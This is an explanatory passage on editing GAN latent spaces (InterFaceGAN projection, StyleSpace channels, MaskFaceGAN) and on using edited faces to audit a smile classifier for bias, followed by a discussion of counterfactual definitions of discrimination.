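The classifier's errors also skew the direction. In the generator from the previous section, blondness is $b = z_1$ and feminine appearance is $g = 0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2$. With perfect labels, the blond direction is $(1, 0)$, and raising $b$ by 2 raises $g$ by 1.2. Suppose instead that the classifier, like the one Sagawa and colleagues trained, tends not to recognize blond men as blond, so that it in effect scores $b + 0.5g$. The fitted direction then points along $(1.3, 0.4)$, and raising $b$ by 2 raises $g$ by about 1.7.

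### Removing a second attribute by projection

To change one attribute and hold another fixed, Shen and colleagues subtract from the direction $n_1$ the part that lies along $n_2$:

$$n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\,n_2$$

In the example, $n_1$ is the blond direction $(1, 0)$ and $n_2$ is the feminine direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is 0.6, so the result is

$$(1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

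This vector has length 0.8, and scaling it to length 1 gives $(0.8, -0.6)$. A step of 1 in this direction changes $g$ by $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$ and raises $b$ by 0.8, so raising $b$ by 2 takes a step of $2 / 0.8 = 2.5$, compared with 2 for the uncorrected edit. From the average face, this step leads to $(2, -1.5)$, the cleaner edit mentioned in the previous section.

The same calculation works for any overlap $\rho = n_1 \cdot n_2$. The subtraction leaves a direction of length $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$. Once scaled to length 1, it raises the wanted attribute by only $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$ per unit step. A change that took a step of $\alpha$ now takes

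$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

The overlaps that Shen and colleagues measured in Progressive GAN give the following increases:

| Attribute to change | Attribute to hold fixed | Overlap $\rho$ | Increase in step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Sex | −0.10 | 0.5% |
| Age | Eyeglasses | 0.38 | 8% |
| Age | Sex | 0.49 | 15% |
| Eyeglasses | Sex | 0.52 | 17% |
| Blondness in the example | Feminine appearance | 0.60 | 25% |
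| Blond hair, estimated from CelebA | Sex | 0.67 | 35% |

Pose hardly overlaps with the other attributes, with all four values between −0.04 and −0.06. To hold several attributes fixed, the editor removes the part of the edit direction that lies in the space their directions span. Adding glasses while fixing both age and sex would require a step about 19% longer. The step grows steeply when attributes nearly coincide, to 2.3 times its original length at an overlap of 0.9 and seven times at 0.99.

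In Shen and colleagues' example images, making a face older also tended to make it look male, and adding glasses changed both apparent age and sex. Projection mostly removed these side effects.

Projection also repairs the faulty blond direction from the classifier that missed blond men. Subtracting the part of $(1.3, 0.4)$ that lies along $g$ leaves $(0.64, -0.48)$ again. But projection needs an accurate direction for the attribute it removes. If blond hair raises the sex classifier's score for "woman", so that the classifier in effect measures $g + 0.5b$, the correction overshoots. Raising $b$ by 2 then lowers $g$ by 1, so the blond version of a man looks more masculine than the original. A tester who checked the result with the same classifier would see no change in the sex score.

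### What the longer step costs

The corrected edit ends at a rarer code, where the generator has had less practice. For an edit that starts from the average face, the corrected end point is less likely than the uncorrected one by a factor of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha^2 \rho^2}{2(1 - \rho^2)}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 2$ this is about a third at an overlap of 0.6, a fifth at 0.67 and one five-thousandth at 0.9.

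The effect of projection on likelihood also depends on whose hair the tester is editing. For a masculine face with $g = -1.5$ and average hair ($b = 0$), the corrected edit ends at a code about a fiftieth as likely as the uncorrected edit does. For a feminine face with $g = 1.5$, the corrected end point is about five times more likely than the uncorrected one, because the uncorrected edit would make the face even more feminine. Projection therefore moves men into parts of the latent space that were rarely sampled in training, and women into parts that were sampled often. If the edited men then show more artefacts, a classifier that reacts to artefacts will seem to treat blond men differently.

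Long steps change more than the chosen attribute, even without projection. Across random faces, the distance $n \cdot z$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 from a given boundary. Shen and colleagues take 5 as the limit because beyond it the edited image no longer looks like the same person. As $\alpha$ grows, the term $\alpha n$ outweighs the original code, and every face becomes more like the same extreme example of the attribute.

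An edit can stay inside this limit and still produce an unrealistic face. The masculine face above ends at $b = 2$, a safe distance from the blond boundary, but its combination of blond hair and masculine features is rare. A tester should check how unusual the whole code is as well as its distance along one direction.

Image quality also has a direction in the latent space. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 flawed images by hand, fitted a boundary in the usual way, and repaired some faces by moving their codes towards the higher-quality side. A blond direction could overlap with the quality direction, in which case making the hair blonder would also make the picture slightly better or worse. The tester could project quality out of the blond direction, as with any other attribute.

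### Where projection stops working

Projection can hold fixed only the attributes that someone has labelled. In one example in *InterFaceGAN*, an edit that held age and glasses fixed made the hair blend into the background. Shen and colleagues suggest training a background predictor and adding its direction to the directions to project out. That would fix this fault, but the method depends on someone noticing each fault first.

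Editing one attribute can change a second much more than editing the second changes the first. When Shen and colleagues rescored 2,000 edited faces from Progressive GAN, adding glasses made people look much older, but ageing them barely affected the glasses score. Sex and glasses showed the same imbalance. The linear model predicts similar effects both ways, because the dot product of two attribute directions is the same in either order. The imbalance may arise because glasses are rare and either present or absent, so a moderate push towards them usually changes nothing visible. A tester who finds that a sex edit leaves hair colour alone therefore can't conclude that a hair edit leaves apparent sex alone.

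In StyleGAN's space $\mathcal{W}$, projection cannot remove the glasses that the age direction adds, because the age and glasses directions are already nearly orthogonal and there is almost nothing to subtract. Shen and colleagues explain that StyleGAN sometimes stores attributes that often occur together as a single "style". They were able to separate age from glasses by projection in $\mathcal{Z}$, but long steps there also change other features, such as hair length and face shape.

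Every layer of StyleGAN receives the code, so an editor can change it in only some of them. When *InterFaceGAN* moved the code along the pose direction in all 18 layers, the pose score rose by 0.51. Changing only the first two layers produced 0.42 of this rise. The same two layers contributed only 0.02 to a smile edit, which depended mostly on the next four. Since different layers control different features, a finer division might separate attributes that remain mixed in $\mathcal{W}$.

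### StyleSpace: one number per feature map

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied the smallest available controls. Each layer of StyleGAN2 works with a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where some visual pattern appears. The layer applies its own linear formula to the code $w$ to get one number for each feature map, which controls how strongly that map affects the picture. These numbers, called channels, together form the style space $\mathcal{S}$ across all layers.

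For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, $\mathcal{S}$ has 9,088 channels, of which 6,048 control feature maps and 3,040 control the conversion to colours. The colour channels affect large parts of the image at once, so they cannot be used to edit hair alone.

To compare the spaces, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces with a generator trained on FFHQ and labelled them with classifiers for CelebA's attributes. They kept the 31 attributes that were common enough and used only the clearest examples of each. They trained simple predictors to predict the attributes from the codes, and scored each space on three measures with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each number in the code relates to at most one attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one number. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

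| Measure | $\mathcal{Z}$ | $\mathcal{W}$ | $\mathcal{S}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Completeness | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Informativeness | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

$\mathcal{W}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ contain nearly the same information about the attributes, but $\mathcal{S}$ arranges it more conveniently. $\mathcal{S}$ also scored higher than $\mathcal{W}+$ in a separate comparison, with 0.63 against 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.81 against 0.64 for completeness. According to Wu and colleagues, this is because changing one number in $\mathcal{W}+$ affects all the feature maps of a layer, whereas changing one channel in $\mathcal{S}$ affects only one.

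### Finding the channels for hair colour

Wu and colleagues used two methods to find useful channels. In the first, they looked for channels that affect a particular part of the face. For each of 1,000 generated faces, they calculated which pixels would respond most to a small change in each channel, and compared these with a map that marks the hair, mouth and other regions. They counted a channel as local if it matched the same region in most faces, and matched the second most common region at most half as often.

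This picked out 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels. About 21% of them, nearly 400, affected hair. The team then inspected the most local channels by eye and judged that 17 of the top 20 hair channels did something meaningful.

The other way starts from examples of an attribute. Suppose the tester has some blond faces. For every channel, the method measures how far each blond face lies from the average of all generated faces, in standard deviations. It then divides the size of the average difference, $\mu_u$, by the spread of the differences, $\sigma_u$:

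$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

A channel scores high for blond hair if its value differs from the average in the same way in nearly all blond faces. Wu and colleagues ranked the channels this way for 26 attributes, using 1,000 examples of each, and inspected the top 30 by changing them one at a time. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that cleanly controlled the attribute on its own, and for 14 of these, the top-ranked channel did so. In tests on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 10 to 30 examples were often enough, whereas InterFaceGAN needs about 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples.

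For hair colour, the results were mixed:

| Hair colour | Single-channel controls found |
|---|---|
| Black | Channel 479 in layer 12 |
| Blond | The same channel, and channel 266 in layer 12 |
| Grey | Channel 286 in layer 11 |
| Brown | None |

Since the same channel controls both black and blond hair, it probably runs from dark to light. That would also explain the missing control for brown. Brown hair lies between the extremes, so brown-haired faces differ little from the average and no channel stands out. A tester could presumably produce brown hair by choosing a middle setting.

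The method also found no single channel for "young", but it found separate ones for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair. This helps with fairness testing because a tester can make hair grey without adding other signs of old age. Some channels still change more than one attribute, and editing a single channel can't separate attributes that the generator has linked within it. The earring channel also changes apparent sex, and Wu and colleagues list sex among the attributes related to blond hair.

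### Measuring side effects with Attribute Dependency

To compare their edits with those of other methods, Wu and colleagues devised a measure called Attribute Dependency. They take generated faces that show little of the target attribute, such as grey hair, and edit each one until a classifier's score for that attribute rises by a set amount. Other classifiers then measure how much the remaining attributes changed.

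Fixing the amount of change in the target makes the comparison fair, because a method that hardly altered the hair would otherwise look clean. Fixing the step length instead would not work as well, since the same step can turn one person's hair pale blond and barely lighten another's. Wu and colleagues find the right step by repeatedly halving the range of possible values until the score differs from its goal by no more than 5% of the standard deviation.

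The measure uses the classifier's raw score, or logit, because the probability computed from it barely moves once the classifier is confident. If $\Delta l_i$ is the size of the change in attribute $i$'s logit and $\sigma(l_i)$ is the logit's standard deviation over generated faces, the average dependency is

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

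where $t$ is the target and $k$ is the number of other attributes, 30 in this case. A companion measure, max-AD, takes the largest change in each face instead of the average. The two can differ greatly. If all 30 attributes move by 0.1 standard deviations, mean-AD is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if lipstick alone moves by 3 and nothing else changes, but max-AD rises from 0.1 to 3. A fairness tester should care more about max-AD, since one strong side effect is enough to mislead the test.

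Wu and colleagues compared StyleSpace, InterFaceGAN and GANSpace on 3,000 faces. GANSpace finds the directions in which codes vary most and relies on a person to work out what each one does. They edited sex, grey hair and lipstick at several strengths. StyleSpace had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes at every strength, and it also had lower max-AD. It changed the person's identity least, as measured by a face-recognition network. In the example images, InterFaceGAN's grey hair edit also added wrinkles, and its lipstick edit sometimes produced a different-looking person. GANSpace's lipstick edit changed the lightness of the face.

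These results favour StyleSpace, but none of the three attributes is blond hair, and the measure depends on imperfect classifiers. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier could give a man wearing lipstick a score that meant "no lipstick". They consider changes in the score more trustworthy than the score itself. Even so, if a sex classifier relies on hair colour, its score will change after an edit that alters only hair colour. The team also scored pairs of images that differed only in fine texture, to estimate how much of the measure is random error. This control cannot correct for a classifier that consistently confuses two attributes, and the set has no classifiers for unlabelled features.

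Editing a photograph in $\mathcal{S}$ raises the inversion problem again. Wu and colleagues compared inversion into $\mathcal{W}$, $\mathcal{W}+$ and $\mathcal{S}$, and found that $\mathcal{S}$ gave the closest reconstructions but the least natural edits. As a compromise, they trained an encoder to estimate the style channels, then refined its estimate with 50 steps of optimisation instead of the usual few thousand. The resulting edits looked free of artefacts.

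### A new direction for every face

Han and colleagues kept the idea of a direction in $\mathcal{W}$ but recalculated it for each face. Their method, instance-aware search, asks which small change to this particular code would most increase the classifier's score for the attribute. It mixes the answer, $d(z)$, with the ordinary fixed direction $d$:

$$\hat{d}(z) = \lambda d + (1 - \lambda)\,d(z)$$

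The editor computes one such direction for the attribute to change and another for the attribute to preserve, then projects the second out of the first. It moves the code by 0.1 along the resulting direction and repeats these steps from the new face, so the path can curve with the latent space.

To choose $\lambda$, Han and colleagues edited faces by increasing amounts and recorded how many changed in the target attribute and how many kept the other attribute. An average of 86.6% kept it when the edits used only fixed directions, compared with 90.3% for the best mixture. That mixture used mostly the fixed direction for the attribute being changed ($\lambda = 0.75$) and only the face's own direction for the one being preserved ($\lambda = 0$). Nearly all of the gain came from using the face's own direction for the preserved attribute. The direction that makes a face look older seems to be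 similar across faces, but the direction that adds glasses differs from person to person.

In a user study, 100 people marked which edited images they found satisfactory. They accepted 69.7% of the images from instance-aware search and 62.1% of those from InterFaceGAN. The gap was much wider for edits meant to change sex while preserving expression, at 76.4% against 51.9%. The accuracy figures are a less independent check than the raters' judgments. The classifiers that guided the edits differed in design from those that scored them, but the guiding classifiers were trained on CelebA, where attributes are correlated.

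Han and colleagues state that their method cannot handle attributes with more than two values, such as hair colour and hairstyle, because it needs a boundary between two classes. A tester could draw one between "blond" and "not blond", as CelebA's labels do, and use it to make hair blond. Editing away from blond is ambiguous, because the hair could turn brown, black, red or grey, and the method will make whichever change lowers the "blond" score fastest. That change may also make the person look less feminine.

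### Keeping the edit inside the hair

A different approach is to limit where the picture may change. *MaskFaceGAN* (Pernuš, Štruc and Dobrišek, 2021) uses a face parser, a network that marks which pixels belong to the hair, skin, nose and so on. To make someone's hair blond, the program searches for a StyleGAN2 code that produces an image in which the skin matches the photograph, the hair covers the same area, and a classifier detects blond hair. It then adjusts the generator's random noise to restore fine detail such as freckles.

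The final image combines the generated picture $I_G$ with the photograph $I$ through a mask $B$:

$$I' = B \odot I_G + (1 - B) \odot I$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. For a change of hair colour, $B$ covers the hair and skin of the original photograph. Everything else, including the eyes, mouth, clothes and background, comes from the photograph, so a blond edit cannot add lipstick. The skin is less protected from unintended changes, because the generator redraws it to make the joins smooth. Pernuš and colleagues tested this on ten faces by reconstructing only the skin and blending it back without any edit. The typical error over the whole picture was about 2% of the brightness range, which is small but may still affect a classifier.

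In a comparison of MaskFaceGAN with five other editors on 100 CelebA-HQ photographs, raters picked its blond-hair edit as the best 56% of the time, against 19% for InterFaceGAN with projection and 7% for InterFaceGAN without it. On Helen, a more varied collection, they picked MaskFaceGAN's edit 41% of the time. The raters judged success, image quality and preservation of identity together, so these figures do not measure entanglement separately. MaskFaceGAN also had a better Fréchet inception distance (32.6 against 76.9 for InterFaceGAN with projection), but that does not measure entanglement separately either, and much of its advantage comes from leaving most of the image unchanged.

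The evidence on entanglement consists of example images. In one blond edit, InterFaceGAN slightly changed the person's skin tone, eyes, ears and clothes, and the background. Projecting out "pale skin" made no visible difference, which fits the finding that directions in $\mathcal{W}$ hardly overlap. Projection helped with grey hair, where it removed some of the wrinkles. MaskFaceGAN showed none of these side effects in the blond edit.

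Edits are less constrained inside the mask. When Pernuš and colleagues changed the shape of the hair, its colour sometimes changed too, until they added a constraint to keep the original colour. Changing the colour could also alter the hair's waves or texture. Parser errors put the edit in the wrong place, and each edit takes two to five minutes per photograph. Copying the eyebrows also means testing blond hair with dark eyebrows, which may not be the right comparison.

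The three main approaches therefore protect a hair-colour test against different faults:

| Unintended change | Projection in $\mathcal{Z}$ | Single StyleSpace channel | MaskFaceGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | Reduced if the tester has a direction for it | Usually small | Prevented |
| Clothes and background | Mostly left | Small if the channel is local to the hair | Prevented |
| Skin tone | Reduced if the tester has a direction for it | Usually small | Limited, but the skin is redrawn |
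| Hair texture or style | Reduced if the tester has a direction for it | Often has its own channels | Possible |
| Faint generator artefacts | Possible | Possible | Possible in hair and skin |

For hair colour, confining the edit to the hair region gives the strongest protection against unintended changes, because it also protects features that nobody thought to label. This is much less useful for age or sex, which affect the whole face. Pernuš and colleagues can also edit these attributes, but only by loosening the requirement that the skin stay the same.

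### Paired codes for balancing training data

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2021), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, used projection to train fairer classifiers. Their example is a hat classifier that relies on glasses because the two often occur together. For each random code $z$, they compute a partner $z'$ with the same hat score and the opposite glasses score. If $w_t$ is the direction of the target, hats, and $w_g$ that of the protected attribute, glasses, both of length 1, and $b_g$ is the offset of the glasses boundary, the partner is

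$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g \cdot z + b_g}{1 - (w_g \cdot w_t)^2}\,\big(w_g - (w_g \cdot w_t)\,w_t\big)$$

The last bracket is the projected direction. The fraction scales it so that the code lands equally far on the other side of the boundary. In the two-number example, the code $(-1, 0)$ has $b = -1$ and $g = -0.6$. Flipping blondness while preserving feminine appearance gives $(1, -1.5)$, with $b = 1$ and $g$ still $-0.6$. The step is again 2.5 long.

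Ramaswamy and colleagues added 160,000 such pairs to CelebA's training photographs, with apparent gender as the protected attribute. For 14 attributes with fairly consistent labels, including blond hair, the average gap between men and women in the share of missed cases fell from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points. Average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell from 83.9 to 83.0. The gap's margins of error are about five points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Pairing does seem to matter, though. On validation data, the gap was 19.7 points when only the unpaired generated faces were added and 16.1 when the pairs were added.

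Edits again worked worst for rare combinations of attributes. Masculine-looking people with arched eyebrows make up 2.3% of the training photographs. When Ramaswamy and colleagues edited faces into this group while trying to preserve the eyebrows, an ordinary classifier's eyebrow score changed by 0.41. For edits into the much larger group of feminine-looking people without arched eyebrows, it changed by only 0.094. They suggest that the classifier may have mislabelled the rare faces, or that the generator finds rare combinations harder to preserve. The second explanation fits the way projection works, since it has to move such faces further, into regions where the generator has had less training.

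They also warn that attributes other than the preserved one can change within a pair. This matters more for testing than for training. Images added to weaken a classifier's reliance on glasses only have to break the correlation between glasses and hats, so an unintended change of hairstyle does little harm unless it regularly accompanies glasses or hats. In a fairness test, the same change could be the reason the classifier's output differs.

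## Testing a smile classifier with edited faces

In 2019, Denton and colleagues used edited faces to test a classifier that labels people as smiling or not smiling. Adding lipstick to a face made a "smiling" label more likely, and adding a goatee made it less likely. Neither should affect the label. But the edits also changed other features, which may have caused some or all of the effect.

### From labelled photographs to flip rates

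Denton and colleagues trained a progressive GAN on CelebA photographs at 128 by 128 pixels. To find attribute directions, they fitted linear boundaries in latent space, as InterFaceGAN does. InterFaceGAN labels generated faces with a classifier, whereas they used real photographs that CelebA's annotators had already labelled. This avoids the classifier's mistakes, but every photograph then needs a latent code, which their encoder $E$ estimates:

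$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\lVert z - E(G(z)) \rVert_2$$

The training program draws a random code $z$, generates the face $G(z)$ and adjusts the encoder to bring its estimate closer to $z$. Training uses only generated faces, so the encoder's codes for real photographs are probably less accurate.

For each attribute, the team computed a direction $d$ of length 1 from 800 codes of faces with the attribute and 800 of faces without it.

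In CelebA, smiling correlates with several other attributes. If people in makeup smile more often, a boundary fitted to makeup could partly separate smiling from unsmiling faces, and the makeup edit would then add a smile. To prevent this, the team made smiling equally common among faces with and without each attribute. They balanced CelebA's "Male" label in the same way.

Balancing reduces this problem but cannot guarantee that an edit changes only one attribute. Take the two-number generator from earlier, with blondness $b = z_1$ and feminine appearance $g = 0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2$. Suppose the tester makes feminine faces equally common among blond and dark-haired ones. The boundary that separates the hair colours perfectly is still $z_1 = 0$, so the edit direction is still $(1, 0)$, and a step of 1 still raises $g$ by 0.6. Balancing stops the fitting program from using feminine appearance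 as a clue to hair colour, but it doesn't change the generator, in which both attributes depend on $z_1$.

For the test itself, the team drew new random codes and compared each face $G(z)$ with its edited version $G(z + d)$. Both pictures come from the generator, so inversion error does not affect the pair, although it may have affected the direction. Let $f$ be the classifier's score for "smiling", between 0 and 1. The score sensitivity is the average change:

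$$S_f(d) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

Opposite changes in different faces can cancel out in this average, so the team also counted how often the label flipped in each direction. With $y = 1$ for "smiling" and $y = 0$ for "not smiling", the flip rates are

$$S^{0 \to 1}(d) = P\big(y(G(z + d)) = 1 \mid y(G(z)) = 0\big)$$

$$S^{1 \to 0}(d) = P\big(y(G(z + d)) = 0 \mid y(G(z)) = 1\big)$$

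They report these rates for six attributes:

| Edit towards | "Not smiling" became "smiling" | "Smiling" became "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Young | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

The lipstick edit flipped nearly ten times as many labels towards "smiling" as away from it. If the edits had only added random flaws to the pictures, labels would probably have flipped both ways at similar rates. The classifier's score also changed roughly in proportion to the size of the step, which makes it less likely that the effect comes from pictures degrading at the end of a long edit.

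### What else the edits changed

Denton and colleagues checked whether the mouth had moved in the edited faces. The expression stayed nearly the same when they edited youth, blond hair, stubble or heavy makeup. The high-cheekbones direction visibly changed the mouth, even though they had balanced the codes for smiling. Real smiles raise the cheeks, so CelebA's annotators may have ticked "high cheekbones" for people who were smiling. Because a smile classifier should respond when the mouth changes, the team concluded that they could learn nothing about bias from this direction.

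The makeup direction did not change the mouth, but it visibly changed the hair in some faces. The team often noticed changes in hairstyle or hair colour when they edited other features, so part of the 12.4% for makeup could be due to hair. The makeup direction may also remove beards, since few people in heavy makeup have one, and removing beards had a similar effect on the classifier in the team's own test. Measuring how much beards contribute is difficult because the beard direction may itself add makeup. Five of the six edits in the table make a face look more typically feminine or more typically masculine, and all five moved the classifier accordingly. These results could reflect five separate biases, or one bias that all five edits trigger through the same unintended changes.

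The result for youth does not fit that explanation. In Shen and colleagues' Progressive GAN, older faces tended to look more masculine. If the same overlap existed here, making a face look younger would also make it look more feminine, which should push the classifier towards "smiling". But most of the flips were to "not smiling", so the overlap would have made the effect of youth look smaller than it was.

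The team's inspection was informal, and they list a large study with human participants as future work. They also warn against inferring causes from the edits. The latent space reflects that makeup and certain hairstyles occur together, but not whether one leads to the other.

### How unintended changes distort the result

The effect of an unintended change depends on how large it is and how strongly the classifier reacts to it. Suppose the edit changes the target attribute by one full unit and changes each other feature $j$ by $u_j$. Let $\beta_t$ and $\beta_j$ be the amounts by which a full unit of each would change the classifier's score on its own. For small changes,

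$$\text{measured effect} \approx \beta_t + \sum_j u_j\,\beta_j$$

A tester who ignores the sum will take the measured effect for $\beta_t$. In the following invented cases, this produces opposite mistakes:

| | The classifier ignores lipstick | The classifier is biased by lipstick |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of lipstick | 0 | +0.08 |
| Unintended change | Mouth moves 0.2 of the way to a full smile | Face becomes younger by 0.4 of a full step |
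| Effect of a full unit of that change | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| Contribution of the unintended change | 0.2 × 0.60 = +0.12 | 0.4 × (−0.20) = −0.08 |
| Measured effect | +0.12 | 0 |

In the left-hand case, the classifier correctly responds to the mouth, but the tester reports a lipstick bias that does not exist. In the right-hand case, the tester finds no bias in a classifier that does use lipstick as a sign of smiling.

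Testing more faces does not solve this. Random errors shrink as the sample grows, but a leak that follows a correlation in the training photographs tends to change every face in the same direction. Even with a million pairs, the tester in the left-hand case would get a very precise but wrong estimate of 0.12.

A small unintended change can distort the test if the classifier is sensitive to it. For a smile classifier, the most serious is a slight movement of the mouth, because the classifier was built to detect smiles. A large change to the background may be harmless if the classifier ignores backgrounds. General measures of how much an edit changed the image therefore cannot show whether the edited image is suitable for the test.

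If the tester can put a limit on each leak and each reaction, the error can be no larger than

$$\sum_j |u_j|\,|\beta_j|$$

If this limit had been 0.03 in the left-hand case, a measured effect of 0.12 would still have implied a true effect of at least 0.09. But the sum covers every feature that affects the classifier, including ones nobody has thought of.

The formula also assumes that effects add up. But lipstick may affect the score differently on a bearded face, and an edit can remove a beard only from someone who has one. If a makeup edit also removed beards, this would affect mostly men, and the average result would depend on how many bearded men were in the sample.

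In the smile test, the full no-beard edit turned 11.8% of "not smiling" labels into "smiling". If the makeup edit removed half as much beard, and flips were proportional to the change, beard removal would account for roughly 5.9 percentage points of the makeup edit's 12.4-point effect, or nearly half.

### What real photographs add

Denton and colleagues also report the classifier's errors on real CelebA photographs. These involve no editing, so no generator can have distorted them.

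| Real photographs | Unsmiling faces labelled "smiling" | Smiling faces labelled "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| No heavy makeup | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Goatee | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| No goatee | 14.7% | 6.7% |
| Young | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| Not young | 17.7% | 8.2% |
| Women, by CelebA's label | 16.5% | 5.0% |
| Men, by CelebA's label | 11.9% | 11.2% |

For makeup, the results from photographs match those from edited faces. The classifier gives more false "smiling" labels to people in heavy makeup and misses fewer of their smiles, so it is more inclined to label them "smiling" whether or not they are. The pattern is reversed for people with goatees, which also matches the edits. The results for youth match only partly. Young people receive fewer false "smiling" labels, as the edits would suggest, but the classifier also misses fewer of their smiles. It seems to be more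 accurate on young faces, and possibly also less inclined to label them "smiling".

This agreement makes it unlikely that generator artefacts explain the whole makeup result. It is weaker evidence against leaks, because makeup correlates with the same features in the photographs as in the latent space. Most people in heavy makeup are women without beards, and the error rates for women and men differ in the same direction.

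The published rates do allow a further check. The classifier wrongly labels 14.4% of all unsmiling faces as smiling. For this to be the average of 19.0% and 12.3%, about 31% of the unsmiling faces must be wearing heavy makeup. The same calculation with 16.5% and 11.9% implies that about 54% are women. If practically everyone in heavy makeup is a woman, as with lipstick in CelebA, then about 58% of the unsmiling women are wearing it. The rate for the other women follows from the average for all women, and the same steps work for missed smiles:

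| Group | Unsmiling faces labelled "smiling" | Smiling faces labelled "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Women in heavy makeup | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| Other women (estimated) | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| Men | 11.9% | 11.2% |

Women without heavy makeup are falsely labeled "smiling" nearly as rarely as men are, so a simple difference between the sexes cannot explain the makeup result. The edits alone could not have shown this. For missed smiles, however, women without heavy makeup fall about midway between the other groups. Beards may explain some of that gap.

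Makeup could still be a proxy for something else that varies among women, such as hairstyle or the occasion of the photograph. The labels may also be wrong, since annotators do not always agree on who is smiling. Some of the classifier's apparent false positives may be faint smiles that CelebA's annotators missed. If faint smiles are more common in photographs of people in makeup, the classifier will seem biased even though it is right. The edited pairs avoid this problem because the test compares the classifier's answers with each other and needs no smile label.

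### Can a tester edit gender or race?

The classifier's response to lipstick and goatees matters to fairness mainly because it may indicate how the classifier treats women and men. Denton and colleagues chose not to edit faces along CelebA's "Male" direction, though this would seem to test that treatment directly, partly because the label treats gender as binary and visible. They argue that reporting results by this label would endorse a classification that harms people who do not fit it. They also point out that celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression, so the edits would change a particular set of features that people commonly read as signs of gender.

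The deeper objection they cite comes from Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, a law article about racial discrimination by police and prosecutors. Courts and social scientists often define discrimination as the effect of changing someone's race while everything else stays the same. The usual objection to this definition is that nobody can change a person's race. Researchers avoid this problem with audit studies, which send employers matched applicants, or matched résumés with different names.

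Kohler-Hausmann argues that the definition itself is wrong. She starts from the view, which most scholars say they hold, that history and social practice created racial categories and skin colour only marks membership of them. Changing the marker then changes the meaning of everything else about the person. For example, if a researcher gives a Black and a white applicant the same high school diploma, an employer may read the two diplomas differently because segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. Giving the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school would send yet another signal. No choice of diploma makes the applicants identical except for race, and in her view an isolated effect of race does not exist: "there is no such thing to measure".

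She still calls audit studies "important and valuable". In her view, they reveal discrimination because their design reflects a moral judgement about which applicants deserve equal treatment. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, applies the objection to machine learning methods that assume race can change while a person's other features stay the same.

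The objection calls into question what counts as an unintended change in face editing. If an edit meant to make hair blond also adds lipstick, the lipstick is clearly a fault. But when lipstick appears in an edit meant to turn a man into a woman, someone has to decide whether it is part of being a woman in those photographs, and a better generator cannot settle that question.

Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) reviews two attempts to rescue the causal approach. Greiner and Rubin propose that the cause is the decision-maker's perception of race, which an experimenter can change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference research and note that it could affect whether courts accept discrimination claims. Weinberger objects that an employer's perception cannot replace race throughout the analysis,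 because it does not explain how earlier discrimination affected an applicant's qualifications. Sen and Wasow instead treat race as a bundle of components and vary them one at a time. Kohler-Hausmann replies that this assumes each component would have the same effects if the others were different.

Weinberger argues that résumé studies vary a signal of race. Employers associate a name with a racial group, and an experimenter can change the name without changing anyone's race. Deciding which signals count as signals of race is partly a social and moral question, but once the researcher has decided, the experiment measures a well-defined effect. This account fits the smile test well because lipstick is a visible feature that can change on its own and, in CelebA, is a strong signal of being a woman.

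In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can change race while leaving all its components alone, but deny that this prevents race from being a cause. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red. "Crimson" and "red" describe the same cause at two levels of detail. Race is likewise a high-level description of many lower-level features and social relations, and changing it means changing some of them. The researcher has to state which ones, in what Mossé and colleagues call an alignment, and others can then dispute the choice.

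"Gender" is a good summary of what influences the smile classifier only if different ways of making a face look more feminine have similar effects. Similarly, "red" is a good description of what makes a bird peck if it pecks at every shade of red. Adding lipstick, adding makeup and removing a beard each flipped between 11.8% and 16.3% of "not smiling" labels, which is fairly consistent. But the three edits could also have similar effects because they all unintentionally change the same other features, so testing this requires edits that change only the intended feature.

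The objection therefore leaves the narrower finding intact. Whether lipstick changes a classifier's answer is a clear question, even if no one can switch gender as a single feature. To draw a conclusion about women, researchers need to list the features they use to represent gender and explain why they chose them. Denton and colleagues say that a beard neither constitutes a social group nor results from belonging to one. Someone who shares Kohler-Hausmann's view might dispute this, since customs about beards and makeup are part of how societies define gender.

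### Searching for whatever changes the classifier's answer

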